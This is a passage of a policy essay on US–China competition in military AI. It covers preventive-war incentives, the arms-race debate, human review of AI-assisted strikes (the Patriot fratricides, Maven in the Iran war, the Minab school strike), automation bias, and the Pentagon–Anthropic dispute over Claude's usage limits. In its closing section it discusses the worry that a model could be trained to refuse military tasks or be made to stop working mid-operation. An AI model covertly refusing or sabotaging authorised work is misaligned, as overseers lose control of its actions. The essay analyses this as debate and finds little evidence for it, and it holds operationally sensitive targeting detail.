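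For states with nuclear weapons, that last result is a strong reason not to start a war over a fading lead in AI. But many ways of using a lead are far less risky than starting a war. A state that is already fighting can switch on a better targeting system with little extra risk or expense, and a state at peace can use AI to break into a rival's networks. Powell did not model these choices, but his reasoning suggests that a state could be tempted to use its lead early even if it expects the lead to shrink only modestly. An important exception is a capability that works only until the enemy has seen it, since using it in a skirmish would waste it.

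The historical evidence is suggestive. Levy observed in *Preventive War* that historians have found this kind of reasoning in many decisions for war. Statistical tests are harder because the argument depends on how much leaders expected the balance of power to shift, not only on how much it did. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* addresses this difficulty. In Powell's model, a rising state should keep the peace while its position improves, but Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, pointed to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway.

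Debs and Monteiro also argued that a visible military build-up should not cause this kind of war. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the stronger state can deter such a build-up before it starts, so the danger comes from investments that are secret or ambiguous. This is less reassuring for AI than for most weapons, because satellite images can show how many ships are under construction but not how well a military has built AI into its planning.

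The argument is also in tension with NSPM-11's promise of an "enduring" advantage. An official who believed that promise would have less reason to hurry than one who shared Work's view that rivals would catch up. Hegseth's insistence on speed suggests that he, at least, does not assume the lead will last.

### Pressures inside one state

Some of the pressure to use an advantage comes from commanders' duty to protect their troops and has little to do with what a rival will do. AI that finds the enemy sooner may save soldiers' lives. Restraint can therefore put them at greater risk for a benefit they may never see, such as a lower chance of escalation.

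Having an advantage also affects whom people blame. Suppose a commander doubts a program that spots enemy drone crews, so she leaves it off, and a crew it would have found kills six of her soldiers. Investigators can ask why she did not use it. If she had switched it on and it had directed a strike at a farmhouse, she might have faced blame for that too, but she could have shared it with the engineers who built the program and the officials who approved it. If her caution prevents such an accident, nobody can easily credit her for it. How strongly commanders feel this pressure is uncertain, and a scandal over a mistaken strike could reverse it.

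Budgets also discourage restraint. Because the January strategy ties money to the use of AI, an officer who holds a system back may lose its funding. Jervis noted that restraint becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex gives a state reasons to value arms for their own sake. In one of Powell's models, rivalry between factions inside a state leads to a war that would not happen if the state acted as one.

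These pressures make a state gain more from using its capability, whatever its rival does. If they add one point to A's payoffs for using its capability in the first game, A gets 4 when B holds back and 3 when B does not. Holding back is then never better for A, even if A is certain that B will hold back. If American incentives look like this, an agreement that guaranteed Chinese restraint would not be enough to produce American restraint. Congress or the Pentagon would also have to change what officers gain from using AI.

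### Whether there is an AI arms race

People often describe this competition as an AI arms race. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejected the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He applied a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who required abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development for defense in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

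That figure is old, but a newer one is unlikely to change the answer. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in one year from the 2020 level, its total budget would have grown by 0.7 percent. Britain and Germany's naval race before the First World War showed up in their budgets because battleships were expensive. Software is cheaper, so two militaries could compete intensely over it without coming near Wallace's threshold. His definition also requires the growth to come from the rivalry rather than from domestic pressures, and the two are hard to separate in the American case.

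Scharre thought the competition was a security dilemma, in which each state might automate more of its forces to keep up with the other until both were worse off. He also worried that talk of a race could make states cut corners on testing because they expected their rivals to do so. In the two-state game, such talk lowers *p*, and a lower *p* can make full use the better choice even if the rival had intended to hold back.

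American politicians have not followed his advice to avoid the language of an arms race. Lawfare, a national security publication, reported Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause in AI development could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation and not to burden AI developers. Neither remark was specifically about weapons, which shows how easily people extend the idea of a race from one kind of AI to another.

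Another objection is that companies, not armies, drive most progress in AI. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that the leading companies seek profit and are not building weapons. It also notes that measures of who is ahead are mixed but point to an American lead. The companies may not be competing for the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry.

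Commercial competition can speed up military competition, though not every new chatbot is a military advance. Armed forces can buy what companies develop for other customers, even if no company sets out to build a weapon, and Hegseth's 30-day rule pushes the Pentagon to do so quickly. China's military buys from commercial suppliers too. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied 338 entities in Chinese military AI procurement and found that close to three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership ties. Those firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other categories of supplier.

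### Whether commanders would use AI they cannot trust

The argument so far assumes that a state gains something by using its AI. An unreliable weapon may miss the enemy or kill friendly troops, so commanders have their own reasons not to use it. Scharre agreed that militaries want weapons they can trust and effective control over their forces. He also noted that equipment built to military standards is often tougher than its commercial equivalent. If commanders refused to use unreliable AI, competition would put less pressure on safety than the race argument suggests.

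The US military has not always been so careful with technology other than AI. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, four crashes killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused the April 2000 crash, which killed 19 of the 30. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush the step that matters most for safety. The F-35 fighter program took 25 years to reach operational use, yet the aircraft went into production before its first test flight.

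Militaries also accept accident rates that would alarm most other organizations. From 2006 to 2020, accidents unrelated to combat killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. An officer used to those risks may consider an AI system good enough when a civilian engineer would not.

The Osprey is weaker evidence for race logic than it first appears. Its manager blamed a funding deadline, and Scharre does not mention a rival with a better tiltrotor. The case shows that officials will skip tests under pressure, but it suggests that budget pressure can be enough. Commanders' caution is probably the best protection against weapons that fail often and visibly, but it offers less protection against AI that performs well for months and then fails in untested conditions.

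### How well China fits the American picture

An American official's estimate of *p* depends on whether China neglects human oversight, as Trump said America's competitors do. The best public evidence on this is what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has tried to buy.

Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on those for command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to merge data from many sensors, recommend decisions, find targets and predict political unrest. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the projects had to be finished within three to six months, similar to the six months Hegseth gave his own projects for a first demonstration.

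These requests show that China is serious about military AI, but they reveal much less about what it has fielded. Most budgets were small, which suggests the projects were experiments, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. They could not tell whether the PLA had adopted any of the resulting systems or whether they worked. Their data did not include classified programs, which might be more advanced. Experts who spoke to Euronews for *Inside China's race to militarise artificial intelligence* (2026) were also unsure how far China has got, though it has displayed self-flying drones and "robot dogs".

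More recent evidence also shows the PLA's interest in AI without proving that it has achieved results. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA had sought servers to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and that it used AI in cyber training exercises. ChinaTechNews's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) adds that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the AI company Zhipu several times, though what they discussed is unknown. The committees' chairmen were campaigning for tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to emphasize the threat.

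China's official position on human oversight contradicts Trump's accusation. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched the PLA's official newspaper for articles stating that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. These articles increased somewhat faster than the newspaper's overall coverage of AI. Lim counted phrases by computer and did not classify each article by hand, so his counts measure how often the newspaper uses this language and cannot establish what officers would do in a war.

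Practice may not follow the newspaper. By early 2026, Xi Jinping had removed five of the six men he appointed to China's top military commission in 2022. Lim argued that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both stem from Xi's distrust of his commanders. Probasco and colleagues also found that the PLA sees AI as a way to make up for its officers' weak decision-making. A military that distrusts its officers' judgment may be tempted to rely on software instead, even if its doctrine keeps a human in charge. But it may also be reluctant to delegate anything to officers or machines.

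Even good AI might not make the PLA much more effective. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) draws on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. It concludes that the PLA could struggle to hit targets it had not planned for in advance, a task for which many militaries want AI. Commanders share authority with political officers, which could slow decisions in combat. Corruption has led to defective equipment and falsified reports, and AI that relies on false maintenance records will give bad advice. The study deliberately looked for weaknesses, to balance a literature that mostly describes China's strengths, and still considers China a formidable opponent.

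The evidence supports the American view that China badly wants military AI and is moving quickly to get it. It does not show that China has fielded such systems widely or abandoned human control, but it gives an American official little reason to be more than two-thirds confident that China would hold back in a war.

Researchers who study the PLA have generally recommended that the United States do more. Probasco and colleagues urged Washington to talk with Beijing about the responsible use of AI that supports military decisions, but also argued that China's short deadlines should push the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. They noted that many of China's requests were meant to offset American advantages at sea and in space. Jones and colleagues found serious weaknesses in China's submarine warfare and recommended that the United States build cheap underwater drones faster to exploit them.

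## How machine speed weakens human approval of strikes

Human approval of each attack is a more demanding restraint than it looks, because its value depends on how much the reviewer can find out before giving it. AI speeds up most of the other work in an attack, so the review becomes the slowest step, and a commander in a hurry may be tempted to shorten it.

### Where AI saves time

American forces often divide the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, they did much of this work with the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to search drone footage automatically. The table draws mainly on Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

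| Step | What the software does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications for possible targets | Decide whether an object is what the software suggests |
| Fix and track | Puts everything on one shared map | Judge whether the information is current |
| Target | Ranks targets and suggests a unit, a munition and a direction of attack | Check that the target is lawful, estimate the harm to civilians, and approve or refuse |
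| Engage | Passes the plan to the unit | Fire the weapon |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and drafts a new target list | Find out what the strike really hit |

Maven saves the most time on gathering and sorting information. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East until 2019, said his staff used to leave a lot of it "on the floor" because they had too few analysts, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

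Maven also reduces the number of soldiers needed for targeting. In exercises, an Army corps using it was about as efficient with 20 soldiers as a targeting cell of 2,000 had been in the Iraq war, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a CSET study covered in the Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 soldiers shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, though not all of them would be decisions to strike.

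Checking targets is much harder to speed up. A reviewer who wants to confirm a target without relying on the software may need a new satellite image or a second analyst's opinion. The checks matter because the software makes many mistakes. According to Pentagon figures that Military Times cited, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts identified 84 percent. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

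### Too many targets, or too little time

A reviewer can fall behind because there are too many targets or because there is too little time to examine any one of them. Engineers would call the first a volume problem and the second a latency problem, and the two need different remedies.

When a military gives the targets on a long list only cursory review, that is mostly a choice about staffing, because reviewers can work in parallel. Suppose it strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, which is roughly what the United States did on the first day of the Iran war. Giving each target 30 minutes of one person's attention would take 500 hours of work. That requires about 21 reviewers on duty at any moment, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Even four hours per target would take only about 500 people, a quarter of the old Iraq cell.

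The real task is somewhat harder than this because targets arrive in bursts, experienced lawyers and imagery analysts are scarce, and a single commander may have to approve every target. But a state that starts a war picks the date, so it can review buildings and other fixed targets for months beforehand.

Adding reviewers does not help when the problem is latency. A missile that flies at 600 meters a second and appears on radar 12 kilometers away will arrive in 20 seconds, and every reviewer would have the same 20 seconds. Detecting the missile at 24 kilometers would double the time. Without earlier detection, commanders have to decide in advance what the defenses may shoot at and let the machine apply the rule.

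Competition affects latency more directly than volume. When a rival builds a faster missile, it forces the defender to respond in fewer seconds. Faster targeting software in a rival's hands does not shorten the time an American analyst has to check a building. It may still create some pressure, because each side wants to hit the other's forces before they scatter, but a military can relieve much of that pressure by hiring more analysts.

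The Cove, a professional education site run by the Australian Army, published a scenario in which an ally's AI recommends a target. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorize the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of them. Nobody can extend the deadline, but the ally's analysts had been building the case for sixteen hours, so an Australian reviewer could have started long before the 90 seconds began.

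### Air defense and the Patriot deaths

Air and missile defense crews have little time to decide whether to fire, and people have died as a result. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23 a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had not been trained to spot false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well.

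After that, the Army kept its launchers on standby. On April 2 another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), an order came to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed a US Navy pilot. A person was supervising in both cases but had little information beyond the machine's own display.

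The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the Patriot systems had misclassified just one flight in 4,000 as a missile, they would have produced about ten false alarms, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have fired at friendly aircraft more often than at Iraqi missiles.

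People without automation also make terrible mistakes at this speed. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Navy investigators found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. Together, the cases suggest that a person with a minute or less and only the machine's data to look at provides very little independent protection, however the rules describe that person's role. They do not, however, make a case for switching the machines off.

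### Jamming in Ukraine

Drone operators in Ukraine have enough time to choose a target, but they can lose contact with the drone before it hits. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio, and enemy jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred meters.

Developers responded with software that keeps following the target after the pilot selects it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army with that software needs far fewer drones per hit, so commanders have a strong reason to use it.

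A drone that finishes an attack on its own is still semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. Better enemy jamming also increases the pressure for autonomy, because it makes a drone that needs no pilot more valuable. Once a developer has built software to finish an attack, building a drone that also picks its target takes less work.

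So far, Ukrainian companies have had practical reasons to leave the final strike decision to a person, as every Ukrainian drone maker interviewed by Military Times said it did. One person in the industry told the paper that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets, not more", because the rest are camouflaged. These companies have an interest in sounding responsible, but their customers would notice if automatic targeting missed camouflaged targets. Pilots can also keep control of a drone despite jamming. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits the drone's range and movement.

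### Maven in the Iran war

The Iran war is the largest known test of AI targeting. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Klare reported that the White House put the total at more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

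It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. The United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades and had moved many ships and aircraft into the region. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of Project Maven, said the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She also said that Central Command, which was running the war, credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds.

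Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks that Democracy Now! played in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. The average pace could have allowed careful human review. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, and spending half an hour on each would take about seven reviewers working around the clock. Central Command has not published how long its reviewers took.

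The speed of the strikes did not win the war. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list, yet Iran was still fighting in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, some of the time commanders saved on review gained them little.

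### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children; other counts range from 156 to more than 170. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object.

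Most accounts trace the error to American records that still listed the school's site as military. The land had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and left a note, but in a system not connected to the one the targeters used, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarized in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software, as The New Arab reported in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

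AI's part in the strike is in dispute. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials who blamed the people who had built the target list. He argued that AI would probably have done better, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

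Bloomberg later gave a less reassuring account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that account, Maven took in the outdated label and recommended the school as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because the Pentagon had cut their numbers.

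These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People made the original mistake, the software passed it on, and staff who trusted the software did not catch it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true in that Maven worked as designed with the data it had, but its designers could have prevented it from recommending targets based on intelligence that was years old. Anthropic's Claude, the chatbot inside Maven, has attracted much of the attention but apparently played no decisive part in the choice of target, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

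The school could not move, and the United States had chosen the day of the attack, so the need for speed cannot explain the failure. If Bloomberg's and CNN's anonymous sources are right, the military had both the warnings and the time to check them, but it went without some of the people whose job was to do so. That looks like a decision to accept less thorough review, though the official findings could contradict the sources.

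The Pentagon has not released those findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported that an early assessment found the United States at fault and that the military opened a formal investigation in March. In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the results within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. Bloomberg reported that officials planned to hold the results until after the November 3 midterm elections, but O'Connor found that they were still unpublished on November 26.

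The findings may not show what role AI played. When journalists and researchers asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that the military had planned with Maven's help, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been involved, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A military that keeps no record of AI's role in its strikes cannot tell whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

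### Congress and the new targeting doctrine

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses were Feldstein, two human rights advocates, the director of a governance institute and an ethicist. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir testified, so the hearing included no official response to the criticism.

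The witnesses' warning has support inside the military. In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argued that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum for how much a person must contribute. It covers an officer who clicks "approve" after two seconds as well as one who studies a target for an hour. He wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase and require meaningful human control at several stages, including during a system's development.

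The Pentagon has begun to plan for people to do less in targeting. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg first reported the revision after obtaining internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that a person starts each action under the existing procedures, whereas the new text foresees systems in which AI could start some steps while a person monitors it. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision had taken several years and reflected lessons from past operations.

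A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. That statement is compatible with the new doctrine, because an AI can start a step without striking anything, for example by sending a drone to look more closely at a truck or by adding the truck to a target list. The official was also describing current tools, while the doctrine is about future ones.

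Still, the change matters for review, because a person who must start an action has to form some view of it first. A person who monitors it can let it go ahead by doing nothing, and has to notice a problem to stop it. Commanders have wanted this change since at least 2020, when the general in charge of defending North American airspace told senators that the military had to move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop" to make decisions fast enough. He was thinking about air defense, where delay is a real constraint, but the doctrine covers targeting in general, including the kind of fixed site that does not require such speed.

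### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who simply agrees with the software delays a strike without making it safer.

The largest experiment in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomy directive, and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant identified whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, and could change their answer after receiving advice. The researchers said the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI, and varied how reliable they said the adviser was.

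Participants' trust in AI varied with how much they knew about it. Those who knew the least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This could be a problem for the Pentagon, because access to GenAI.mil may be moving many of its staff from no knowledge to a little. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and trained officers may behave differently.

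Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave an opinion that the researchers had chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The images were deliberately hard to remember, which gave participants good reason to doubt themselves, but a tired officer looking at a blurry image would have good reason as well.

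The timing of an AI's advice seems to affect how well people judge. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge criminal defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterwards. A military could therefore hide the software's recommendation until the reviewer has reached a conclusion, but this would take more of the reviewer's time, which AI targeting is supposed to save.

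Evidence from real operations is thinner and more contested. Journalists at +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that reviewers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged by a program called Lavender. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the figures baseless and said the software only helped analysts cross-reference intelligence. The military did catch at least one error, according to Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI. She told Democracy Now! that an AI translation in Gaza had confused a word for "payment" with a weapon's payload and put people on a target list.

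Standard tests of AI models would miss this problem because they measure only the model. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for testing the people and the software together, under the time pressure and hierarchy of a real operation. For the Pentagon, that would mean putting false targets into exercises and counting how many of them the reviewers approve.

### Whether AI targeting can protect civilians

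The best argument for AI targeting is that people are also unreliable. They misread images, forget notes and panic, as the *Vincennes* and Minab both show. Albergotti compared AI targeting to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers do. Software could also run checks that no staff has time for. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski proposed tools that would alert operators when civilians entered an area or when a site no longer matched the image planners had used. The second alert might have saved the school in Minab.

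Maven already has some features of this kind. Its map can mark schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike, but it protects a school only if somebody has entered it as one.

The evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths is weak. No public data compare strikes planned with and without AI, and the department's statement about Iraq suggests that it could not produce such data. The department eventually acknowledged one civilian death in that case. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

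Better accuracy might not reduce total harm, because AI also makes more strikes possible. If AI allows ten times as many strikes, as CSIS estimated for the first day in Iran, average civilian deaths per strike must fall by 90 percent to keep the total the same. The war in Iran was still going on after nine months, so it does not support the argument that faster strikes save lives by ending wars sooner, though a future war might.

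Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, doesn't fully agree with either side. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks will make the same errors faster. He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". The January strategy gives program managers little reason to request them, because a tool that prompts an officer to wait may do badly on the strategy's measures of speed and use.

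## What happened when an AI supplier set limits on military use

A company that makes an AI model can also restrain its use in war by refusing to supply it for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, kept two such limits in its work for the Pentagon. In early 2026 Hegseth told the company to drop them. When it refused, he declared it a risk to national security.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries". The dispute therefore shows what happens when a supplier that is willing to support military use asks for a fairly narrow restraint.

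### Two limits in a contract

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

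These limits worked only if the Pentagon honored them. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general rule in his AI strategy, which required the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

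Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the supply chain risk label is more typical for companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential, and he refused the terms on February 26.

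The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. Hegseth gave his own department up to six months to switch to another supplier. An immediate switch would have been impractical because the war with Iran began a day later and the military was using Claude in its targeting software. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

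Negotiations continued after Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation on March 2. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close".

### The Pentagon's argument

In a democracy, elected leaders decide how to fight, within limits set by law. Amodei answers to Anthropic's owners and board, and voters cannot remove him. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, put the point well when it said that a company may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

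The principle doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits were sensible. Another supplier might forbid uses that most Americans support, or change its limits after gaining a new investor. A military that bought from several companies would also have to teach its officers several sets of rules, and someone would have to interpret phrases such as "mass surveillance" during an operation.

Michael's more practical worry was that Anthropic might interfere with a tool that troops were using. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile cannot make that call. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*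 (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports about the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

Little evidence supports that fear. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. It also accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it.

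The Pentagon's argument is stronger for future models. The military will want new versions, and Anthropic trains each one. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May that AI three months from now would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier could train the next model to refuse certain military tasks, and the Pentagon might not discover this until a commander needed one of them. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, which should reveal obvious refusals, but subtle ones would be easier to miss under Hegseth's 30-day rule.

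Any supplier could pose that risk, even one that signs an "any lawful use" clause, because it could still train a model that refuses. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it had to base its case on trust. A buyer can reasonably trust a company less if the company openly objects to some uses the buyer may want. But a company that planned to sabotage its product would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

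### Anthropic's argument

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which operate without human involvement, mainly because he thought current frontier models were not reliable enough to control them. He also wrote that the safeguards such weapons need did not yet exist. He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and thought fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defense one day. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

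In a January email to Michael, Amodei said he based his proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic knows its models best, and manufacturers routinely tell customers what their equipment cannot safely do. Customers can usually ignore such warnings at their own risk, but Anthropic wanted a contractual right to forbid the uses it warned about. The Pentagon could also reply that an unreliable model should fail the tests in Directive 3000.09. How reassuring that is depends on whether Hegseth keeps those tests when he revises the directive.

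Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Until recently, it had too few analysts to do much with scattered records about millions of people. AI can automatically assemble those records into a full picture of anyone's life, and no court or legislature has clearly decided whether the government should be allowed to do this.

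Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would have ruled out very little that the Pentagon wanted to do. But he and Amodei probably meant different things by these terms. Amodei may have counted buying and analyzing commercial data as mass surveillance, even though it may be legal, and "human involvement" could mean only that a commander switched the weapon on.

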